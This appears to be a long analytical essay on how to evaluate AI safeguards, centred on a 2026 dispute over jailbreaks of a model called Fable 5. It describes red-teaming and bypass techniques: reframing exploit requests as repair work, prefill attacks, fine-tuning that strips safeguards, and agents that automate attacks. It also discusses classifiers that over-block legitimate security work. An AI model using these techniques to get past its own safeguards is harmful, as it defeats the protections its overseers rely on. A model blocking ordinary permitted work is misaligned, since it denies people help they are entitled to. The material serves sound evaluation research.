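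In November 2024 the FTC brought a case against Evolv Technologies, which sells AI weapons scanners for the entrances to schools and stadiums. Evolv had advertised that they would detect weapons and ignore harmless belongings. According to the FTC's complaint, the scanners flagged laptops and water bottles, and in 2022 they missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. The FTC said the false alarm rate was 50% after the school switched to a more sensitive setting. Evolv settled, agreeing to stop making unsupported claims and to let some schools cancel their contracts, so no court ruled on the evidence.

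A demonstration with a pistol in a bag could have gone perfectly without supporting Evolv's claim. The rule covers what a company says about its product, not the product's quality, so the scanners may still have been worth buying for some customers. Experts would presumably expect the evidence that an AI safeguard resists jailbreaks to include adaptive tests. But the rule doesn't define "resists jailbreaks", and in June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed about what it means.

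### The evidence at the launch of Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers that redirect requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) shows how much hacking ability the classifiers have to block. In one test, a model has to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) for the Firefox browser. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. If the classifiers work, an attacker using Fable 5 should do no better than one using Opus 4.8.

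The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), reported that an external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. A reader would naturally assume that people had spent those hours attacking Fable 5. The system card shows that they were attacking Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, and that Anthropic estimated the hours from the number of attempts. It also describes several other tests:

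| Test | System attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bounty, about 100,000 attempts | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | No universal jailbreak, two that worked on single tasks |
| Private bounty, 2,000 submissions | Fable 5 | No jailbreaks |
| Automated attacker, up to 400 turns | Fable 5 | 5% of tasks completed |
| 30 public jailbreaks, tried by an outside partner | Fable 5 | No harmful requests answered |
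| UK AI Security Institute, a few hours | Fable 5 | Answers to single hacking questions |
| The same, about two more days | Fable 5 | Some steps of longer attacks, but no reliable complete ones |
| Trajectory Labs, five days adapting an earlier attack | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | One Firefox exploit |

Fable 5 perfectly passed a static test of 30 public jailbreaks, but when the institute's experts adapted their attack to the same safeguards, they got answers within hours. The institute cautions that its times don't measure how robust Fable 5 is compared with other models, because the testers first had to adapt their methods to long agent tasks.

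The automated attacker ran on a version of Opus 4.7 without its usual refusals, so a stronger attacker might have completed more than 5% of the tasks. The same attacker completed 57% of them against Opus 4.8 with its ordinary safeguards, which is good evidence that the new safeguards were better. SC Media quotes Anthropic as saying that most of these tasks were simple and unrepresentative of real hacking. In the bounties, participants couldn't automate their attacks through the developer interface or go back a step after being blocked, but real attackers can do both.

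Anthropic made one testable prediction, that the classifiers would hold up for several days of continuous attack by top experts. Whether the institute had already refuted it depends on what counts as holding up. The launch announcement defines a universal jailbreak as one that lets a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards. The institute had only made progress towards a jailbreak that meets this definition. Someone who counts any answer to a forbidden hacking question as a break would say that the safeguards had failed on the first day.

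### The first jailbreak claim

Soon after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator announced that he had "liberated" Fable 5, and posted screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It said Pliny had got the model to continue after it refused, which leaves the separate classifiers running. Anthropic argued that a real jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack.

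The point about which model answered is fair, since Fable 5 passes some requests to Opus 4.8 and a screenshot may not show this. But refusal training is also a safeguard, and Pliny seems to have got past at least some of it. Anthropic also said it had reviewed recent use and found no successful attempts to get dangerous content, though it couldn't have counted any it failed to detect.

### The Amazon report and the order of 12 June

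On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic. According to a person familiar with the discussions, cited in Politico's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

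On Friday the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and Fortune (2026) reports that the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

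The two sides describe that Friday differently. According to Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the risk and refused to fix the jailbreak. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and never explained the threat. Anthropic says the government had given it only verbal evidence.

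The government published neither the order nor its reasons, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) pointed out, so its case comes mostly from unnamed officials. That case appears to be that Fable 5 contains everything that makes Mythos 5 dangerous, and only the safeguards keep the public away from it. If Amazon's researchers could get past them within two days, so could a hostile government. An official told Axios that other companies' models weren't a national security threat because none exceeded the bar Mythos had set, which would explain why the order named only Anthropic. Officials also thought the company was overconfident. They told Cai and Haslett that they had run Amazon's findings past the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof".

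Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up only a few minor, already known flaws. It said other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. It also argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release anything. The UK institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, which supports this last point.

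### What Amazon's researchers had found

Amazon didn't publish its report, but Anthropic gave a copy to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who helped create the Pentagon's first bug bounty. Her account, *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, is the best public description by an outsider. She explains that the researchers asked Fable 5 to review programs for security problems, using some programs with known flaws and some new ones in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused. The researchers then presented the work as a repair job, and turned the results by hand, in several steps, into scripts that test whether the repairs work.

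Moussouris argues that this wasn't a jailbreak. Defenders find, fix and test flaws every day, and she thinks nobody could block such requests without making the model worse at defence. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that dozens of security experts signed an open letter making a similar case. According to the letter, other models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi, could reproduce the findings. Moussouris notes that her colleagues hadn't read the report, so the letter is good evidence of what security workers think AI models can do, but not an independent check of Amazon's results.

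The experts who shared the government's concern mostly expressed it in private. They include Amazon's researchers and perhaps people at the National Security Agency, though officials haven't said what the agency concluded. Readers can't weigh these experts' unpublished arguments, which is a reason to be less sure that Moussouris is right, but not to think she is wrong.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, gives more detail than the company's first statement. It says Fable 5 produced code in one case demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. Several weaker models could also find the same flaws.

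This is a good argument that Amazon's particular outputs did no harm, but it doesn't show what the technique would do on harder programs. The flaws were easy enough for weaker models to find, so Mythos 5 would have found them whether the technique unlocked all of its abilities or only simple repairs. To tell which, someone would have to test the technique on tasks that Mythos 5 can do and Opus 4.8 usually can't, such as the Firefox exploits. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the comparisons it describes cover only the cases in Amazon's report.

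The exploit code is also harder to dismiss than the rest. In a later post, Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk activities it expects its hacking classifiers to block. At least one of Amazon's outputs therefore looks like something the classifiers were supposed to stop, even if a small model could have written it. Moussouris describes the same work as testing patches. Both descriptions may be right, because a script that tests a patch often has to try to exploit the flaw.

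The Trajectory Labs result, which Anthropic had published at launch, is arguably more worrying than Amazon's. Trajectory Labs exploited a flaw in Firefox, the kind of task where Mythos 5 most clearly outperforms Opus 4.8. If the same jailbreak worked on Fable 5, it would give an attacker help that weaker models rarely provide, but it may not work because part of the classifier system is specific to each model. The jailbreak also took skilled people days to adapt and didn't carry over to other tasks.

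### "Blocked in over 99% of cases"

After the order, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) confirms the June dates and criticises the policy as volatile.

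Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. This is a static test, because it repeats a jailbreak that the developer has already fixed. It shows that the patch works, but not how long an expert would need to find a variation that gets through. The institute's testers needed only hours to get past the original safeguards.

The figure is also hard to interpret because Anthropic doesn't say how many cases it tried, or whether a case is a single attempt or a whole task. If a case is a single attempt, an attacker could keep trying, although Anthropic says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help. It would be more useful to give Amazon's researchers the new classifier, pay them to get past it, and report how many hours they spent. Fable 5's clean result on FAR.AI's leaderboard in July doesn't replace such a test, because those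 attacks were static too.

Several important claims in this dispute rest on Anthropic's word alone, including the 99% figure, the tests of weaker models on Amazon's cases, and the opinion of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If so, a centre inside the department that issued the order thought highly of the safeguards that had prompted it. But Anthropic doesn't say what attacks the centre tried, how long it spent or what it found, and a company's account of praise for its own safeguards is much weaker evidence than a report from the centre itself.

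Lifting the controls isn't strong evidence that the safeguards had improved, either. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to new models, dedicated staff and computing power for testing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the two weeks as work to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The classifier, the promises or both may have satisfied officials.

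### The safety margin and its cost

Anthropic called Amazon's finding minor partly because it fell within the safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a classifier scores each request's risk from 0 to 100, and harmful requests score 70 or more. Anthropic could block only those requests, but it blocks everything above 40. Now suppose a jailbreak lowers every request's score by 20 points. A harmless request drops from 50 to 30 and gets through, but a harmful one drops from 75 to 55 and is still blocked, so the attacker has beaten the classifier without getting anything dangerous. A jailbreak that lowered scores by 40 points would get both requests through.

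The margin is a sensible design, and with it we should expect small breaks even when the system works as intended. These breaks are still a warning because the same classifier screens the harmful requests, so someone who has found a 20-point trick may be on the way to finding a 40-point one.

The safety margin burdens legitimate users. At launch, Anthropic said that the safeguards redirected requests in fewer than 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) observes that this figure includes correct blocks as well as mistakes, so the share of sessions with a wrongful block must be lower. But an average over all users doesn't show which users are most affected. If 4% of sessions were about computer security and the classifiers interrupted every one of them, the overall rate could still be under 5%, yet the model would be useless to security workers. The open letter describes Fable 5's refusal to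 do basic defensive tasks as a joke among security workers on launch day.

The system card reports that Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests in a test run without Anthropic's usual instructions to the model. That test covers general policy areas, and it may not count a request as refused if Opus 4.8 answers it instead, even though the user didn't get the model they asked for. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

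Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, so Moussouris was partly right that blocking the behaviour would hurt defenders. The school that made its Evolv scanners more sensitive faced the same trade-off. In July Moussouris was still complaining about "trigger-happy guardrails". Anthropic has since adjusted the balance, including for biology. For the later Fable 5.1, which is better at hacking, Anthropic again chose a wide margin but reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch.

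### Scoring how bad a jailbreak is

The dispute showed that developers and governments had no common way to say how serious a jailbreak is. Soon after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
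- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The scores add up to a level: 0 (informational), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) or 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. The scorer can raise the calculated level, for example if a narrow jailbreak uncovers a serious new flaw in widely used software, but can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0.

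Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken an AI model at that time and used it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. Doing the same today would give no gain, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, that jailbreak would also get level 0, however easy it was to use. Rating jailbreaks this way helps a developer decide what to fix first, since treating every forbidden answer as an emergency would leave less time for the serious ones.

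The gate at zero can underrate a jailbreak, though. People demonstrate jailbreaks on tasks they can safely check, which are often easy. If the scorer judges only the outputs in the report, a technique that could unlock much more may get level 0 because its finder tried it on old flaws. The draft allows people to raise a score, but they would need a reason to, so the scorer should test the technique on harder tasks before giving it a zero.

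The comparison with other tools can also excuse too much. If attackers have jailbroken two companies' equally capable models, each company could say that the jailbreak of its own model adds nothing because attackers can use the other one. Both would be right, but attackers would still have the dangerous ability. Scoring each jailbreak against models with working safeguards would avoid this.

Discoverability is hard to judge. The draft scores a technique 0 for discoverability if finding it took months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter is keeping it secret, but a hostile government that had found the same technique would also keep it secret. Scores may also depend on who assigns them, since a developer has an interest in low scores and a rival or an annoyed official may want high ones. Anthropic calls the draft imperfect and has asked for criticism.

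The scale has already affected how Anthropic describes its evidence. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic's main claim was that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. For Fable 5.1, it says that it has found no evidence of a *critical severity* jailbreak. That wording does not rule out a jailbreak at level 3, so a reader has reason to ask how many jailbreaks the company knows about at each level.

### Two claims that can fail separately

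The dispute is over whether a safeguard is broken when someone gets any behaviour it was meant to block, or only when an attacker gains something they couldn't have got elsewhere. The first standard suits a claim about the safeguard itself, such as "Our classifiers block exploit development", which one reproducible exploit refutes even if a weaker model could have written the same code. The second suits a claim about harm, such as "Fable 5 gives attackers no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 does". Refuting that takes an output that Opus 4.8 couldn't have produced.

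Amazon's report, as Anthropic and Moussouris describe it, is evidence against the first claim but has very little bearing on the second. The government treated it as refuting both. Anthropic had reason to object, but its own tests didn't establish the second claim, because nobody has shown what happens when a skilled attacker uses the technique on harder targets.

The claim about harm should matter more in deciding whether to recall a model, since every known safeguard eventually fails the strict test. The claim about the safeguard is still worth testing, because testing can disprove it early and with little effort. Outsiders need only an account and a list of forbidden tasks to check it, whereas checking the claim about harm requires access to Mythos 5, the weaker models and people who can tell a routine bug from a dangerous one. Very few organisations have all three. Ma (2026), in *'It's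 not a jailbreak'*, quotes a policy researcher, Ben Murphy, who fears that the order will make AI companies less willing to discuss weaknesses with the government, where such discussion matters most.

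## How strong an attacker to assume, and how long a result stays valid

Whether a safeguard holds depends on who attacks it and when. A filter that stops a student with one account and a few hours may fail against a government laboratory, or against the same student a year later with a better AI model. Researchers disagree about which attacker a test should assume.

### Full knowledge or realistic limits

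Nasr and colleagues assume a strong attacker who, following Kerckhoffs's principle, knows the defence's design. They don't count needing a day on a cluster of ordinary AI chips as a barrier. They accept defences that rely on limits to computing power, as ciphers do, if breaking them would take more computation than current technology can deliver.

The opposing view is that a test should assume the kind of attacker the service will face. Someone attacking a hosted model, which runs only on its developer's computers, needs an account, can send only so many messages, can't see how the filters work and may get banned. Hadley points out in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) that the developer can also update, restrict or withdraw the model and see who is using it for what. Safe ratings make similar assumptions about the attacker. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards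 for Open-Weight LLMs*, give the example of the TL-15 rating, which certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating is still true if a thief with an hour and better tools gets in.

Any attack open to a limited attacker is also open to a stronger one, so results carry over in one direction only:

| Attacker in the test | If the safeguard holds | If it breaks |
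|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge, large budget | It should also hold against weaker attackers | Weaker attackers may or may not get through |
| Stated limits | It holds only within those limits | Stronger attackers can get through too |

(A safeguard "holds" here only if the attack was a good one. Designers with full access to their own image classifiers often failed to break them because of faults in the attack.)

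A limit on attempts protects a system only to the extent that getting around it is expensive. Suppose a service bans an account after ten blocked requests, and a new account costs $20. An attack that needs 5,000 tries would use up 500 accounts, or $10,000, while one that needs 50 tries would use up five, or $100. Bans are therefore much more effective against attacks that need many tries than against those that need few, and Nasr and colleagues often needed only a few dozen. Some attackers can also afford many accounts. Anthropic, for example, attributed a pool of nearly 5,000 to Alibaba.

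The dispute is easier to resolve if we separate the attacker's knowledge from the attacker's budget. Testers should nearly always assume that the attacker knows the design, since a secret has to leak only once and is then easy to copy. A limit on the attacker's hours or money can be realistic, as long as developers state it in the claim and it suits the harm. A $5,000 limit may be sensible for a fraudster, but it is far too low for a hostile state that wants help with a biological weapon. Developers can also run the same attack with bans and rate limits switched off and then on, to show how much of the protection depends on them.

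### Open-weight models

Hardly any of these realistic limits apply to open-weight models. Anyone who downloads the weights (the model's internal numbers) can run the model privately, without an account that could be suspended. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) explains that access rules can't protect such a model and that its developer can't control its inputs or outputs. Every user of an open-weight model has white-box access, which may look like an extreme assumption for a hosted model.

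These users can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. A few steps of fine-tuning can remove ordinary refusal training, so researchers have tried to build durable safeguards, which fine-tuning can't remove or can remove only with much more work.

Two safeguards from 2024 seemed promising. RepNoise trains a model so that its internal activity on harmful questions resembles random noise. Its designers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. TAR applies a similar method to knowledge about weapons, then trains the model to resist attempts to restore that knowledge. Its designers claimed that it withstood up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

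Qi and colleagues retested RepNoise and TAR, mostly with attacks that the designers claimed their safeguards could withstand. The original RepNoise tests had always used the training examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three training speeds, the most successful of the five runs left the model about as harmful as one with no safeguard. They also repeated three attacks on TAR that its designers had reported as failures or partial successes. A model protected by TAR scores about 25% on a multiple-choice biosecurity test, the same as guessing. For each of the three attacks, the most successful of five runs raised the score to more than 60%, close to that of the unprotected model.

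Other small changes mattered too. Both attacks became more reliable when Qi and colleagues replaced the designers' own training program with a widely used one. An early version of TAR scored 25% on plain-text questions, but over 45% when the questions were in the model's usual chat format and a person or another model read the full answers. TAR also seems to have worked partly by making the first steps of fine-tuning unstable, and a slightly different training schedule avoided that instability. This resembles the obfuscated gradients in image defences, which hindered the attacker's tools without removing the weakness.

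Both models still contained the harmful knowledge. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on just 100 harmless examples restored much of its ability to answer harmful questions, which could not have happened if the safeguard training had erased that knowledge.

TAR's designers had also reported an average over 28 attacks, 20 of which were the same attack with different settings. Only two used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources, and LoRA broke the safeguard. An average can hide such failures. For example, if 26 attacks left the score at 25% and two raised it to 60%, the average would be 27.5%, which looks like a success, but a real attacker would use one of the two that worked. The safeguard also reduced the model's score on a test of school mathematics from 74.4% to 4.8%.

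*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) reports that its safeguard, TAR, holds for 500 steps of fine-tuning but that results vary at 1,000. This is a narrower, more useful claim of the TL-15 kind. Its weakness is that an attacker can keep fine-tuning after 500 steps.

### Durable safeguards since 2024

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes filtering dangerous material out of the text a model first learns from, so that an attacker has less to recover. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, calls this the biggest leap so far. The post says that refusal training survives a few steps of fine-tuning and TAR survives hundreds. It also argues that if attackers have an AI model to help with the engineering, a durable safeguard mostly just raises their costs. An attacker who has the filtered-out material can still train the model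 on it or paste it into a prompt.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing material related to cyberattacks from the training data but keeping general programming skills (*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model*, 2026). The company said it aimed not to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", a more modest goal than making the model useless to hackers. Hacking probably relies heavily on ordinary programming skill, so it may be hard to filter out one and keep the other. Filtering may work better for biology, where dangerous knowledge depends more on particular facts.

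Durable safeguards have mostly done poorly in independent tests. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, point out that these safeguards are built on the assumption that an attacker has to teach the model to be harmful. Models often contain the harmful material already, so a jailbreak may be enough. On three benchmarks, simple and well-known attacks raised the attack success rate from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise argues that resistance to fine-tuning is an incomplete test, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activity much more easily than they can fine-tune it.

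Open-weight models also let users write the beginning of the model's answer, which is called prefilling. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine note that prefill attacks had received little systematic attention (*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, 2026). In November 2026, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine tried one on Kimi K3.1 Pro (*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*). The model gave harmful help on 0.3% of direct requests and on up to 99.4% when the same short text opened every answer. They published this five days after Moonshot released the weights.

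The most useful test of an open-weight model is to remove its safeguards and measure what it can do. If the stripped model gives no serious help with weapons, the durability of its safeguards hardly matters. If it does give serious help, the developer needs very strong evidence that the safeguards are durable, and no published safeguard has such evidence. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* provides software for this kind of test and finds no public sign that leading developers of open-weight models rigorously run such tests.

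### Automating the adaptive attack

Researchers have tested against weaker attackers partly because very few people can design a good adaptive attack. After breaking 13 defences in 2020, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate the work. Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) then automated part of it in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*. They divided the experts' methods into reusable pieces, such as attack algorithms, loss functions and ways of making a network easier to attack, and wrote a program that searches for a combination suited to each defence. On 10 of 24 defences, the program found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the rest it did about as well or slightly better. Yao and colleagues still thought that a program could not invent truly new attacks.

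By 2025, AI agents could attempt an entire attack on a defence. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gave agents the code of 51 image defences from published research and 24 simplified versions written for teaching. An agent succeeded if it reduced a classifier's accuracy to less than half its original level.

| Agent | Simplified defences broken | Published defences broken |
|---|---|---|
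| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |

The attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. Many of the failures had little to do with security. Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't get 20 of the 51 published defences running in a usable form, and the 16 that used an obsolete version of a programming library survived every agent because of that old code. Agents have become far better programmers since then, so the 21% figure is weak evidence of what they can do today.

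In 2026 agents began to design better attack algorithms than people had. *Claudini* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 received 33 existing white-box methods with their results, then repeatedly wrote and tested new ones. The best existing method got 47.5% of 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons past GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open safety classifier from OpenAI. The agent's best methods from two separate runs got 75% and 80% past it. Another of the agent's methods, developed on unrelated models without using Meta-SecAlign, succeeded in all 50 test cases against the larger version of Meta-SecAlign, compared with 82% for the best earlier method. The task was only to make the model print one particular word, so the result is better evidence of control over the model than of harm.

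The agent made most of its progress by recombining and tuning existing methods, and it did much worse without the library of earlier attacks. Tramèr and colleagues may therefore still be right that new ideas are hard to automate. But they used well-known tools to break the 13 defences they studied, so an attacker can break a defence without a new idea.

*Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) extends this to products. An AI system acting as a researcher looked for weaknesses in two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each running on several models. With one attack on each new test case, it succeeded in 47.0% of cases on average, compared with 32.8% for the best search method. But it used a stronger model than the search methods did. When all used the same model, it led in two of three scenarios and tied for first in the third.

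*Claudini* argues that automated research of this kind should be the minimum test for any new defence. That seems right, since designers can no longer say that a serious adaptive test is too expensive. But passing it isn't conclusive, because the result depends on how good the attacking agent is. Automation also weakens the case for assuming an unskilled attacker, because attackers who lack the skill can increasingly buy it.

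### Why results expire

An unchanged safeguard can become less effective as attacks improve. For example, the *Claudini* agent found a better attack on Meta-SecAlign, although the model had not changed. In tests by Kurakin and colleagues, Gemini 4 Argon withstood three older attacker models but not a newer one.

A red-team result can give a rough idea of how quickly this happens. Suppose people need $H$ hours on average to find a jailbreak, and outsiders together spend $r$ hours a month looking. If every hour has the same chance of success, the chance that nobody has found one after $t$ months is

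$$e^{-rt/H}.$$

With $H = 1{,}500$ and $r = 500$, the chance is 72% after one month but only 14% after six. Anthropic's public demonstration in 2025 attracted about 3,700 hours of attempts in one week, and automated attackers can add many more. A company that wants its claim to last six months therefore needs a plan for finding and fixing new jailbreaks, even if its red-team figure is high.

Releasing a new model doesn't necessarily fix old weaknesses. In May 2026 FAR.AI published a test of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026, *Security Stress Test*). The model refused every harmful request when the testers asked directly. But a jailbreak that somebody had posted on social media for its predecessor, V3.2, worked unchanged on 100% of the requests and took about 15 minutes of effort. Two other attacks, which took 45 and 150 minutes, each worked on 99.6%.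 A simple static test before release would have revealed that the old jailbreak still worked. DeepSeek can add protection to its own service, but it can't repair copies that people have already downloaded.

DeepSeek later commissioned an outside test of a newer version, V4 Pro 0813. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that the two sides agreed the fee in advance and that DeepSeek had no power to change the findings. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that the test found improvements but that attackers can still bypass the safeguards. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) also describes the protections as fragile. The 100% figure from May therefore shouldn't be quoted for the newer version, although it still applies to every surviving copy of the older one.

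Developers can also retrain a safeguard without changing the product's name. Claude Fable 5 launched with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the list of permitted and forbidden topics and retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. The weaker model had also changed, from Claude Opus 4.8 at launch to Claude Opus 5. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally blocks harmful biology and research with both good and bad uses, but the announcement gives no figure for its resistance to jailbreaks.

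FAR.AI's leaderboard found no universal jailbreak for biology on Fable 5, but it came out in July and so covers only the old classifier. The change could matter because it narrowed the safety margin. In the earlier invented example, the classifier blocked everything that scored above 40, so a jailbreak that lowered a harmful request's score from 75 to 55 still failed. If the developer raises the threshold to 60, the same jailbreak succeeds. Anthropic says the new classifier is also better at telling harmless questions from risky ones. Harmful requests may therefore get higher scores now, and the protection may be as good as before, but finding out requires attacking the new version.

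### Dating a claim and deciding when to retest

Besides a version and an end date, a claim about a safeguard should therefore state when the test took place and which events would void the claim early. The invented company with the nerve-agent filter could add:

> This claim lapses before 31 August if we change the model, change either filter or its threshold, give the model new tools, or relax our account rules. It also lapses if anyone reports a jailbreak that works on this release or a closely related model, or if a new public model proves clearly better at attacking than the one we tested with.

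A company can't repeat a lapsed claim until somebody has tested the system again, though the claim may still be true. A result showing that a safeguard failed should stay valid longer than one showing that it held. If a jailbreak worked on the last version, a buyer should assume that it works on the new one until a test shows otherwise.

Expert red-teaming after every small update would be impractical, but developers can match the test to the change:

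- After any change, replay every known jailbreak, including those for earlier models, and check a set of harmless requests for wrongful blocks.
- After retraining the model or a filter, also run an automated adaptive attacker with a stated budget, using the best attacking model available.
- After a major release or a large cut in what the filters block, bring in outside experts and report their hours.

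Open-weight developers need to do all of this before release, because they can't withdraw or repair the copies afterwards. An end date is of little use for such a model, since people can keep attacking it for as long as anyone has a copy. The developer has to judge whether the release would still be acceptable against the attackers of several years from now, which can't be determined from today's tests.

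## Combining kinds of evidence into one argument

A developer deciding whether to release a model may have benchmark scores, two red-team reports, a proof about its output filter and a year of incident records. Each covers something different, and none is enough on its own to decide the question. A safety case uses such evidence to support a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The UK introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and they have since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

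*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. The writer starts with a top claim and splits it into subclaims until each is small enough to check. A good case also includes rebuttals, which are reasons a claim might be false, and responses to them. For the invented company with the nerve-agent filter, one subclaim might be that a skilled outsider can't get correct instructions within 100 hours. The evidence is that a red team tried and failed. An obvious rebuttal is that the team wasn't skilled enough, and the company could respond by showing that the same team broke a deliberately weakened copy of the system.

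In the simplest safety case, the developer argues that the model can't do the dangerous thing at all. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls this an inability case. Once a model has the ability, the developer has to argue that the safeguards keep that ability from people who would misuse it.

### The UK institute's five principles

The AI Security Institute recommends five steps for evaluating safeguards:

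1. **State the requirements.** The developer says what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes.
2. **Make a safeguards plan.** The plan covers safeguards inside the system (such as filters), safeguards on access (such as identity checks) and maintenance that keeps both working.
3. **Document the evidence.** This can include red-teaming, fixed test sets and automated attacks, and third parties should gather or assess some of it.
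4. **Plan regular reassessment.** The developer keeps retesting the safeguards after launch, using better methods as they appear.
5. **Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.** The developer writes a justification, shows it to outsiders for criticism and ideally publishes a version with the sensitive parts removed.

The fifth step is the hardest because the developer must decide how much evidence is enough. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* raises the questions of what to measure and where to set the threshold for a given level of risk. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) offer one answer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, a joint project of the institute and several research groups.

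### From red-team hours to expected harm

Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The top claim is that the guarded model doesn't raise the expected harm above a threshold $T$. These are the main subclaims, with rebuttals added for illustration:

| Subclaim | Evidence in the example | Possible rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
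| The model adds serious risk only by helping novices along one known route | Experts' reading of tests of the model's abilities | It may help along a route nobody listed |
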